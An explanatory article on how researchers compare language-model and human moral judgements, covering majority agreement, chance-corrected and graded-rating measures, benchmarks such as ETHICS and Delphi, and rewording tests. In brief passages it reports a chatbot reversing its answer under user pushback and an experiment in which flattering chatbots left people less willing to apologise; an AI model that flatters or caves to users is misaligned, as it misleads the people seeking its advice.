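# Measuring how well AI moral judgements align with human ones, beyond majority agreement

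## What is compared when AI and human moral judgements are compared

Studies comparing AI and human moral judgements put the same moral questions to people and to an AI system and measure how closely their answers match. Today the systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual method, which comes from machine learning, is to collect answers from people, treat the most common one as correct, and count how often the model gives it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models on moral questions in *Beyond Verdicts*, and found that three quarters check the models against a reference answer of some kind.

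A result such as "85% agreement with human judgement" depends on five choices that the number does not show: the item, the reference population, the form of answer, the elicitation method and the score. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) takes its dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. One post, which can illustrate all five choices, asks whether the writer was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. Suppose that the writer is a 35-year-old woman with savings and that her brother has a place on a two-year course.

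### The five parts of a comparison

The *item* is the case that people and model both judge. The writer's choice of details can sway the judgement. If the text mentions that the brother covered her rent for a year when she lost her job, many readers will turn against her; if it also mentions that he dropped out of two earlier courses, some will side with her again. The forum version is also one-sided, since only the sister tells it. Language models train on Reddit text and may have memorised the forum's rulings, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a plain retelling without the forum's jargon. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the commenters had judged the original post while the models judged the retelling. Any detail lost in the rewriting can make the answers differ for reasons unrelated to morals.

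An *annotator* is a person whose verdict on an item the researcher records for comparison. A *verdict* is an answer such as "acceptable" or "wrong", without the reasons for it. The annotators together form the *reference population*. For the sister's refusal, they could be the forum's volunteers, paid crowd workers, a representative national sample or a panel of ethicists. Existing studies have used groups ranging from crowd workers to experts. Russo and colleagues concede that their commenters lean towards people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing private matters in public. Someone from a family in which the eldest child pays for the younger ones' schooling might well see the refusal as a breach of duty. If few such people comment on the forum, the "human judgement" in the final figure is mostly that of people who grew up with other expectations.

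The *form of answer* limits what anybody can express. The forum allows five rulings: the writer is in the wrong, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. Russo and colleagues kept only the comments that chose one of the first two and recoded them as "unacceptable" and "acceptable". A commenter who thinks neither sibling did anything wrong drops out of the data, as does one who wants to know whether the sister had made a promise. A scale from 1 (entirely wrong) to 7 (entirely fine) records degrees of approval, though two people who both tick 5 may mean different things. Free text keeps the most detail, but a person or another model has to decide which verdict each reply amounts to, and can get it wrong. The wording of the options also matters, since many people would call it generous to pay and still call it acceptable not to.

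Many studies also collect a *rationale*, the reason a person or model gives for a verdict. Two annotators may both accept the refusal, one because the money is hers and the other because the brother would waste it. The central point of *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) is that matching labels do not show that people and models rely on the same moral grounds. For both people and models, the stated reason may not be what caused the verdict.

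*Elicitation* is how the researcher gets a verdict from the model. It covers the wording of the request, the number of times it is sent, the model's settings and the format of the reply. In their basic set-up, Russo and colleagues instruct the model to act as "an impartial moral evaluator", reply with one of two words and add a short rationale. They send the request once for each human verdict on the item, so a post with thirty comments gets thirty model answers. Other researchers vary the order of the questions, try several wordings, or compare long prompts with minimal ones to see whether the verdict changes. The elicitation of human verdicts gets less attention. The forum's commenters came across a story and chose to judge it, without being asked for a considered opinion in a fixed format.

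Last comes the *score*, the rule that turns two sets of answers into a number. Say that 100 annotators judged the sister, 64 finding her refusal acceptable and 36 unacceptable, and that a model gave "acceptable" in nine runs out of ten. Three reasonable rules then give three quite different impressions:

- Compare the model's commonest answer with the majority's. Both are "acceptable", so the model gets full marks on this item.
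- Compare the shares. The model accepts the refusal 90% of the time and people 64% of the time, a gap of 26 percentage points.
- Pair a random model answer with a random annotator. They agree with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.612, or about 61% of the time.

These results are all calculated correctly, but a reader who sees only "100%" will form a very different picture of the model from one who sees only "61%". The 100% result does not reflect the view of the 36 people who thought that the sister behaved badly.

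### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The common short description, given in IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, is that these models predict the most likely next word from patterns in enormous collections of human writing. Developers then train the model further towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such step, in which the company's model, Claude, writes two responses to an invented request for relationship advice and a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow the company's written principles. So a verdict on the sister reflects both what people have written about siblings and money and what a company considers good advice.

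Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM that a language model's output is a plausible continuation of the prompt and that no moral reasoning takes place. The fact that a model predicts the next word does not quite establish this, because it describes the form of the output and not the computation that produces the probabilities. Researchers can compare verdicts without settling whether the model reasons, which is part of the method's appeal and also one of its limits.

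The picking step explains why the same question can bring different answers. Suppose that, after reading the sister's story, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 and "unacceptable" 0.3. A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how far the software favours the likelier option. With two options and an original probability p for the first, the adjusted probability is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

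At T = 1 this leaves the probability of acquittal at 0.7, so about three runs in ten condemn the sister. At T = 0.5 the probability rises to about 0.84, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the likelier option, so a hundred runs give a hundred acquittals and the model looks certain. Russo and colleagues ran their models at both 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1, where the answers were closer to people's. The spread at T = 1 also differs from a spread among people, because thirty condemnations in a hundred runs all come from one system with one set of probabilities, whereas thirty-six annotators who condemn the sister are separate people, most of whom would probably condemn her again tomorrow.

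A model's answers vary partly by chance, but any change to the input text can also change their probabilities. Such changes include a different order of options, a line giving the model a role, or an earlier turn in the conversation. Anthropic describes a case in which an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversed its answer about whether a user's text messages were anxious and clingy after the user pushed back. A benchmark that includes each question only once, in a new conversation, will not detect this kind of reversal.

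The order of the verdict and rationale also matters. Russo and colleagues prescribe a format with the verdict on the first line and the rationale on the second, so the written rationale cannot have produced the verdict. Some newer models generate long reasoning before they answer. Their verdicts depend on that reasoning, which may differ from one run to the next.

### Predicting people, agreeing with them, and being right

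A high score could support at least three separate claims: that the model can predict what people will answer, that its own answers match theirs, or that its answers are correct. Readers may take the score to mean that the model "has human values", a phrase that doesn't distinguish between these claims.

A model's ability to predict people's moral judgements is separate from whether it agrees with the majority. In the forum example, 64% accepted the sister's refusal and 36% did not. Suppose a model estimates that 65% of the forum would accept the refusal, but answers no every time a researcher asks whether the refusal is acceptable. Its estimate is accurate, but it agrees with the minority. A second model might accept the refusal every time but estimate that 95% of the forum would too. It agrees with the majority but overestimates that majority by 31 percentage points. The same distinction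 applies to people, since a campaign manager can forecast a vote to within a point after voting for the losing candidate.

Prompts often switch from one of these to the other. Besides the impartial evaluator, Russo and colleagues tested a version that casts the model as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, and both versions feed into the same score. The impartial wording asks for a verdict, while the Reddit wording comes closer to asking for an imitation. The same pollster model could do badly under one wording and well under the other. Such personas help check whether a mismatch comes from the forum's demographic make-up, but a good result would then be evidence that the model can portray those people. It would not show whether the model would advise the sister as they do.

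Correctness is harder to establish from agreement. If most of the 64 overlooked a line in which the sister promised to pay, a model that agrees with them scores well for the same oversight. Agreement with people can still be evidence that a model is right, and the evidence is better when the annotators read carefully, know the relevant facts and judge independently. Commenters who can read each other's replies are less likely to judge independently. Snoswell and colleagues hold that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, in which case there may be no single correct verdict on the sister for a model to match.

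### What people use the answers for

Which of the three claims matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that wants posts labelled by its own community's standards needs a model that predicts that community's judgements, and it doesn't matter whether the model would reach the same verdicts unprompted. Snoswell and colleagues mention content moderation and healthcare chatbots that advise on treatment decisions among present uses, but give no figures for how common either is. A woman who types in the story of her brother wants to know whether she is doing right, and learning that most people would side with her is at best a clue to that.

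Good counts of specifically moral questions are rare. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them to about 639,000 from unique users. It classified roughly 38,000 of those (6%) as requests for personal guidance, meaning users asked what they should do. Ethics was one of nine topics in these conversations. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76%, leaving 24% for ethics and the four other topics. Ethics' share probably understates how many conversations involved moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and the sister's question could easily be filed under money or relationships.

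Surveys cover a broader range of uses, including some unrelated to advice. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, which include advice on relationships and life choices but also amusement and role play. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and 12% never did. Those participants were heavy users in general, so the 45% figure is a poor estimate for the public.

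There is better evidence on how people's reliance on AI judgement is changing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use by whether the user hands a judgement over to the model or wants help in forming one. One of their four types of task is normative judgement, where some users want a ruling on who was wrong and others want the considerations on each side. Across all four types together, handing over became more common between 2023 and 2026. The researchers also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who tended to underestimate how much they handed over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an extreme form, in conversations that could run past 200 exchanges, where users kept asking the AI whether they were doing the right thing and often adopted its standards.

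Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that most people would not prefer to take ethical advice from a computer, although their attitudes shift once they see how good the guidance can be. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) reports surveys of US Latter-day Saints in which acceptance of AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about 25% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. These figures measure willingness to take such advice, not actual use.

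The advice seems to affect the people who take it. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people talked to chatbots, some of them built to flatter. People who talked to the flattering chatbots were more convinced that they were in the right and less likely to apologise or make amends. A model that tells the sister what she hopes to hear could therefore make her less likely to apologise to her brother, whether or not the forum would have agreed with the model.

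Researchers compare AI and human moral judgements in several ways. Majority agreement counts the items on which the model gives the same verdict as most annotators. Correlation and error measures on graded scales reflect how wrong people think an act is, so small differences count less than large ones. Distributional alignment compares the spread of a model's repeated answers with the spread of people's answers. Analyses of disagreement try to separate annotators who differ in their values from those who misread the item or could not decide. Comparisons by group, or by individual annotator, show whose verdicts a model matches most closely when people disagree. Cross-country studies change the reference population and often the language. Comparisons of rationales check whether the model and people give the same reasons. Approval studies use no reference answer, and human judges instead rate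 what the model wrote.

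## Agreement with the majority answer

The usual score begins by reducing the human answers on each item to one. The *majority label* is the verdict that most annotators of an item gave, and *majority agreement* is the share of items on which the model's verdict equals that label:

majority agreement = (items on which model and majority label match) / (all items).

In the sister's case, 64 of 100 annotators accepted her refusal to pay, which makes the majority label "acceptable". A tie leaves no majority label, so researchers recruit an odd number of annotators, drop tied items or break ties at random.

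### Correcting for chance

A model can score well even if its answers have nothing to do with the items. Suppose that 80 of 100 items have the label "wrong". A model that always answers "wrong" matches 80 labels and scores 80%. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for comparing two sets of labels, takes out the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the model's verdicts and the labels were unrelated but each verdict stayed as common as it is. p_e is the sum, over all verdicts, of the model's share of that verdict times the labels' share. The model that always answers "wrong" has p_e = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Its observed agreement is also 0.8, so its kappa is 0.

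Another model might reach 80% agreement by matching 66 of the 80 "wrong" labels and 14 of the 20 "acceptable" ones. It answers "wrong" 72 times, so p_e = 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.632, and kappa is 0.168 / 0.368, or about 0.46. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *Fleiss' kappa* applies a similar correction to agreement among several annotators, and researchers use it mainly to describe how much people agree with one another.

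Kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels. With 50 "wrong" and 50 "acceptable" items, a model that matches 46 of each has 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.84. With 95 "wrong" and 5 "acceptable" items, a model that matches 88 of the "wrong" items and 4 of the "acceptable" ones also has 92% agreement, but its kappa is only 0.46. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the label counts, and kappas from benchmarks with different label mixes are hard to compare.

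### ETHICS and the clear-cut case

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the benchmark that did most to establish agreement with the majority answer as the measure for moral questions. It has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd workers wrote most of them, often as near-identical texts with different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. For the short commonsense items, workers described a narrator doing something clearly wrong, then wrote a second version in which the narrator did nothing clearly wrong.

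Other workers then labelled the examples again. In the justice, duty and commonsense parts, five people judged each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. For virtues, all three annotators had to agree. The longer commonsense stories came from the same kind of Reddit forum as the sister's case and needed at least 100 votes, with 95% or more on one side, so the sister's case, with 64% support, would have been excluded. These votes were upvotes on comments that gave a ruling, so the voters were not judging independently. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

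Hendrycks and colleagues made these exclusions deliberately because they wanted to test whether models had learned the basics. In the documentation, they warn against using ETHICS for moral dilemmas or for cases on which people differ significantly. However, they set aside about 1,000 contested Reddit posts, where neither side received more than 60% of the votes, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. The models could often predict the answer of a clear majority, but they were poor at telling contested cases from clear ones.

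The early results are hard to compare across the five parts because the parts use different scoring rules. The best of the 2020 models, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder test made up of examples that simpler models tended to get wrong. It scored 60% on justice and 85% on commonsense morality, but most of that gap may come from the scoring rule. On justice, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a related group correctly. Random guessing on four two-way questions succeeds one time in sixteen, or about 6%. If errors are independent, 60% on groups of four corresponds to about 88% on single examples, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60.

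### Delphi and the charge of giving advice

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach to present Delphi, a language model trained to judge short descriptions of everyday acts. Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements from existing datasets, including ETHICS. It could adjust to small changes of context. For example, it called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general model. Part of this gap reflects Delphi's practice with the dataset's conventions, since GPT-3 had not been trained on the Norm Bank. Delphi also brought the approach to a much larger audience, as the public could put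 questions to it online and did so more than four million times.

Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of *descriptive* ethics, meaning that it learned what people judge to be right or wrong. They argued that people do not agree on the general principles of morality, and that scientists who programmed in principles of their choice would be imposing their own values. They drew on a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for general patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. The parallel is loose, because Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent judges, while the Norm Bank contains quick answers from crowd workers and material from Reddit.

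Within weeks, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published the best-known criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, which argued that Delphi turned a description of opinion into moral advice. A survey can show that most respondents condemn an act, but Delphi answered "It's wrong" about acts nobody had surveyed, which is a claim about what somebody ought to do. They argued that a system that makes such judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers call it.

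They added that the variety of views, which Jiang and colleagues counted as a strength of the data, becomes a problem when a model has to give one answer. A description of a population should include conflicting judgements, but an adviser who holds all of them contradicts himself. They also didn't accept the average opinion as a substitute for ethics, because moral views develop through argument and dissent, and a dataset records them at only one moment. Some of the data wasn't about morality. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral.

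Part of this criticism concerns wording. If Delphi had answered "most of the American crowd workers in our data would probably call this wrong", the charge that it gives advice would be much weaker, although a user might still take the answer as guidance. In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues present learning from examples as one half of a larger method. The other half, which Rawls added in 1971, uses principles of justice to correct widely held beliefs. Presenting the method this way concedes a good deal to the critics, because a model trained only on common opinion cannot make that correction.

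### After Delphi

The measure remained common after the controversy. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the number of papers on the moral competence of language models has doubled about every 14 months since 2020. Most of the 69 papers they surveyed still use a reference answer, and only 10 assess whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range. *JETHICS* (2025) adapts the ETHICS categories to Japanese and, like ETHICS, excludes examples on which evaluators disagreed.

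The models tested have changed more than the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models on ETHICS, and Delphi was a specialist model, whereas researchers today mostly test general-purpose chatbots. This makes the score more relevant to products people use, but memorisation is a risk, as it was with the forum's rulings. Snoswell and colleagues point out that newer models may have trained on published benchmarks, and that 66 of the 69 papers rely on fixed test cases.

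### What the majority label loses

The majority label does not record how large the majority was. Suppose that half of 100 items have a *consensus level* (the share of annotators who gave the most common verdict) of 99%, and the other half have a level of 51%. One model departs from the majority on ten of the 51% items, and another on ten of the 99% items. Both score 90%, but 49% of annotators agree with the first model on the items where it departs from the majority, while only 1% agree with the second. Averaged over all 100 items, 74.8% of annotators share the first model's verdict and 65.2% share the second's. Researchers could show this difference by reporting majority agreement separately for high-consensus and low-consensus items, which would help anyone deciding which model to give to users.

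On close questions the label can also be a matter of luck. Jiang and colleagues had three crowd workers assess each of Delphi's free-text answers and went by the majority, and panels of that size are still in use. Suppose that 60% of a population finds an act wrong and 40% finds it acceptable. Three people picked at random will return "acceptable" if exactly two of them, or all three, come from the minority:

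3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352.

So the label is the minority's verdict about 35% of the time. For the sister, with her split of 64 to 36, the chance is about 30%. Adding annotators helps, but slowly where opinion is close:

| Split in the population | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 80 to 20 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 60 to 40 | 35% | 32% | 25% |

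*Chance that the majority of a random panel gives the minority's verdict.*

Filtering by agreement only partly solves the problem. If at least four out of five annotators must agree, an item on which people split 60 to 40 still passes about 42% of the time, and roughly one in five of the items that pass are labelled with the minority's verdict. ETHICS is probably less affected than these figures suggest, because its writers set out to describe clear cases. A dataset that draws on real disputes lacks this safeguard, though statistical models that weight annotators by their reliability can correct some of the errors.

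Even with perfect sampling, majority labels can contradict each other. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three judges agree that the sister's refusal was wrong if, and only if, she had promised to pay and such a promise would bind her.

| | Did she promise? | Would the promise bind her? | Was the refusal wrong? |
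|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each judge's answers are consistent. Judge B thinks the brother's two abandoned courses released her from the promise, and Judge C thinks a vague remark at a family dinner was not a promise. Yet the majority answers are inconsistent: she promised, the promise binds her, and she did nothing wrong in breaking it.

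If a benchmark includes the three questions as separate items, a consistent model can get at most two right, so a model must contradict itself to score 100%. The researcher could instead derive the third answer from the majority's answers to the first two questions, which makes the refusal wrong, or poll the judges on the third question alone, which makes it acceptable. The label therefore depends on the procedure, even with the same three judges.

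List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule for combining judgements on linked questions can accept every consistent set of individual views, give each judge equal weight, treat every question the same way and always return a complete and consistent result. It is hard to tell how often this problem affects moral benchmarks, because most include only one question about each case. Labels for different cases could still contradict each other, particularly when different annotators assign them.

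### What the measure is good for

Researchers still use majority agreement despite these objections, partly because it takes little work. Once annotators have labelled a dataset, scoring another model takes a few lines of code and nobody has to read its answers. The result is a single, easily understood number, and researchers can use it to compare models if they keep the items, labels and prompts the same. Richer measures need more answers per item, more annotators or trained readers.

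Majority agreement also suits items on which nearly everyone agrees. When 98% of people condemn an act, the size of the majority adds little, and a panel of three will almost never choose the wrong label. The kind of contradiction List and Pettit described cannot arise if the majority on every linked question is that large. The label may even stay the same with different annotators. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten people in India judge each short commonsense item in their test set, and the majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and misunderstandings.

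A low score on such items is a warning sign. Hardly anybody disputes that kicking a dog is wrong, so reasonable disagreement can't excuse a model that approves of it. A high score is less informative because it covers only moral questions on which people already agree. Users are more likely to seek advice about cases like the sister's.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

When annotators disagree, even an ideal model is unlikely to match every label. Suppose a model always gives the verdict that most of the population would give. It matches the majority label of a random three-person panel 97% of the time on items with a 90 to 10 split, and 65% of the time on items with a 60 to 40 split. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, the model should score about 81%. The remaining 19% are mismatches due to the random choice of annotators, which a better model could not remove. A score well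 above 81% would need an explanation, such as luck or prior exposure to the labels.

Researchers often try to show this ceiling by reporting human agreement beside the model's score. The human figure is usually the rate at which two annotators agree with each other, while the model's figure is its agreement with a majority, so the two aren't directly comparable. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every item, two chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always gives the more common verdict matches a three-person majority label about 90% of the time. The model scores higher because it always gives the typical answer and the majority vote has already removed most of the individual variation from the labels. A reader who sees 90% beside 68% may instead conclude that the model has better moral judgement than people.

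A fair comparison must score the person and the model against the same label. The researcher can hold out one annotator and form the majority label from the others. In the 80 to 20 example, with three others forming the label, the held-out annotator scores about 74%. If the annotator's own vote counts towards a three-person label, the score rises to 84%, because that vote helped decide the label. The model still scores higher than the held-out annotator, at 90%, and this difference is legitimate because any single person will sometimes hold a minority view.

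The mismatch can also make a model look level with people. Machidon reports that leading models agree with the majority 88 to 89% of the time, next to 88% agreement among the human annotators. With three annotators per item and two possible verdicts, 88% agreement between pairs means that the annotators were unanimous on about 82% of items and split two to one on the rest. On average, an annotator then matches the majority about 94% of the time, counting their own vote as part of that majority.

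## Correlation and agreement on graded ratings

A majority label does not record how wrong an act is. Forgetting a brother's birthday and emptying his bank account may both get the label "wrong", though hardly anyone thinks them equally bad. So researchers ask for a number instead, often from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They average the human ratings of each item and usually report the correlation between these averages and the model's ratings. This correlation can be very high even when the model's rating differs from the human average on nearly every item.

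### Three measures on four acts

Suppose that people's average ratings of four acts, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that a model rates the same acts 1, 4, 7 and 10. *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the pairs of ratings follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Here x is the human rating of an act, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the acts. The human ratings differ from their average of 5 by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The model's differ from their average of 5.5 by −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. The products of these differences add up to 30, and their squares add up to 20 for the humans and 45 for the model, so r = 30 / √900 = 1. This is the highest possible value, although the model matches the human rating on only one of the four acts. Adding a constant to all the model's ratings, or multiplying them all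 by a positive number, leaves r unchanged, so r cannot show that a model is too lenient or too extreme.

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. In the example it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 point. It is easy to interpret but depends on the scale, because one point matters more on a 1-to-5 scale than on a 0-to-10 scale.

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a third measure in 1989, the *concordance correlation coefficient*:

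ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

The covariance s_xy is the average product of the differences, 30 / 4 = 7.5. The variances s_x² and s_y² are the average squared differences, 5 for people and 11.25 for the model. So ρ_c = 15 / (5 + 11.25 + 0.25), or about 0.91. ρ_c reaches 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical, and it falls when they differ in average or spread.

Two models can make different errors and still get the same scores on all three measures. A second model that rates the acts 3, 5, 7 and 9 also has a correlation of 1, a mean absolute error of 1 and a concordance of 0.91. It rates every act one point too high, whereas the first model exaggerates the differences between acts. *Mean squared error*, which squares each gap before averaging, separates them (1.5 for the first model, 1 for the second) because it gives large gaps more weight. Plotting each model's ratings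 against people's would also show the difference.

### High correlations with large errors

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known correlation in this field. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers, describing acts from yelling at a server to saving someone from a moving car. The prompt included 16 other scenarios with ratings as examples. The model's ratings correlated at .95 with the average human ratings, and in one of the five datasets the correlation stayed above .93 for every gender and age group. The researchers also checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios.

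They cautioned that this was "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings may be unusually easy to predict, because moral scenarios tend to have obvious features such as a deliberate act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

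The choice of scenarios probably raised the correlation too. If a set mixes rescues with assaults, any model that can tell the two apart will get a high correlation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives average ratings for 30 of the same scenarios, slightly reworded to a common format. Human averages and those of GPT-4o-mini correlate at .99. But the human averages fall into two clusters, with 16 acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and 14 between −3.5 and −1.9. The correlation works out at about −.09 within the first cluster and .56 within the second. With only 16 items, the true figure for good acts could well be moderately positive. Still, nearly all of the .99 comes from telling good acts from bad ones, which majority agreement would already have shown.

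The same averages give a mean absolute error of 0.89 points on the scale from −4 to 4. On 29 of the 30 items, the model's rating is further from neutral than people's. Lin's coefficient, at 0.96, barely reflects this error. Its denominator includes the spread of the items, so an error of nearly a point looks small in a set with many extreme acts.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues examined this problem in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (the version of GPT-3.5 that produced the .95 correlation) and GPT-4o. The correlations were high again, but the models' ratings differed clearly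 from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found a similar exaggeration in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where GPT-4 models' preferences mostly ran in the same direction as people's but were often stronger.

The models also used few distinct values. Across the 60 situations, one gave only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. This is partly because the mean of hundreds of ratings can fall almost anywhere, whereas one person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine different answers. More seriously, Ohio State University reports that the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. A psychologist who used such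 a model to choose two equally bad acts for an experiment could end up with two that people rate very differently.

Even with newer models, a high correlation with human ratings does not guarantee close agreement. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people in the United States. Four models correlated between .93 and .97 with the human averages. GPT-5 reached .97 with a mean squared error of 1.00, while Qwen-3-32B, whose correlation was no higher, had an error of 0.57. On survey questions about family and gender roles, GPT-4.1 correlated better with national averages than Llama-3.3-70B did (.60 against .50) but had the larger mean squared error (0.43 against 0.34). The better model therefore depends on whether the user needs the right order or the right numbers.

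Some of the error is sampling noise. Dillion and colleagues (2026) split the human ratings in half at random 1,000 times, and the averages from the two halves differed by 0.23 points on a typical item. They therefore reasonably warn that a statistically significant gap between model and people may not matter in practice. But the noise floor (the error that even a perfect model would show) is roughly 0.12 points, because only the human average would have sampling error and the whole sample is twice the size of each half. GPT-5's mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about one point.

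They also report that GPT-5's ratings were not significantly higher or lower than people's overall. This doesn't answer Grizzard and colleagues, because the test averages positive and negative gaps, which can cancel out. A model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low can easily show no significant overall difference. In the 30-item data from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's signed gaps average only −0.15, although the typical gap is six times that size.

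### Rewording an item to change its meaning

High correlations on published scenarios don't show whether a model responds to what an act means or to familiar wording. To distinguish these, Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of each of their 30 items, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning, sometimes with a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

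GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur rated both versions ten times each, after seeing example ratings. Centaur is Llama-3.1-70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. If the models responded to meaning as people do, their ratings should have changed as people's did.

| Change in wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
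| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescued *a kitten from a tree* / *a tree from a kitten* | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

*Average ratings before and after rewording, from Schröder and colleagues; the wording here is shortened.*

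Across all 30 items, rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlation between human and model ratings fell from .97–.99 on the original items to .46–.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it is based on, which casts doubt on its developers' claim that it can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

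The drop in correlation overstates the change a little. People's average ratings were less spread out on the reworded items, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 1.3 points instead of 2.9. A narrower spread lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, calculated from the published averages, also rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points.

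Dillion and colleagues (2026) object to the reworded items. One has a person closing a lift door "before an elderly mosquito could get in", which is hard to rate sensibly. When they asked people how confusing each item was, the reworded items averaged 2.70, against 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how to rate the reworded items. With newer models included, the average error was still 1.08 points larger on the reworded items than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and adjusting for human disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

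They also rewrote 72 of their own scenarios so that the meaning changed but the text stayed coherent. The models' errors were only 0.08 points larger on the rewritten scenarios than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance, and the correlations stayed between .89 and .95.

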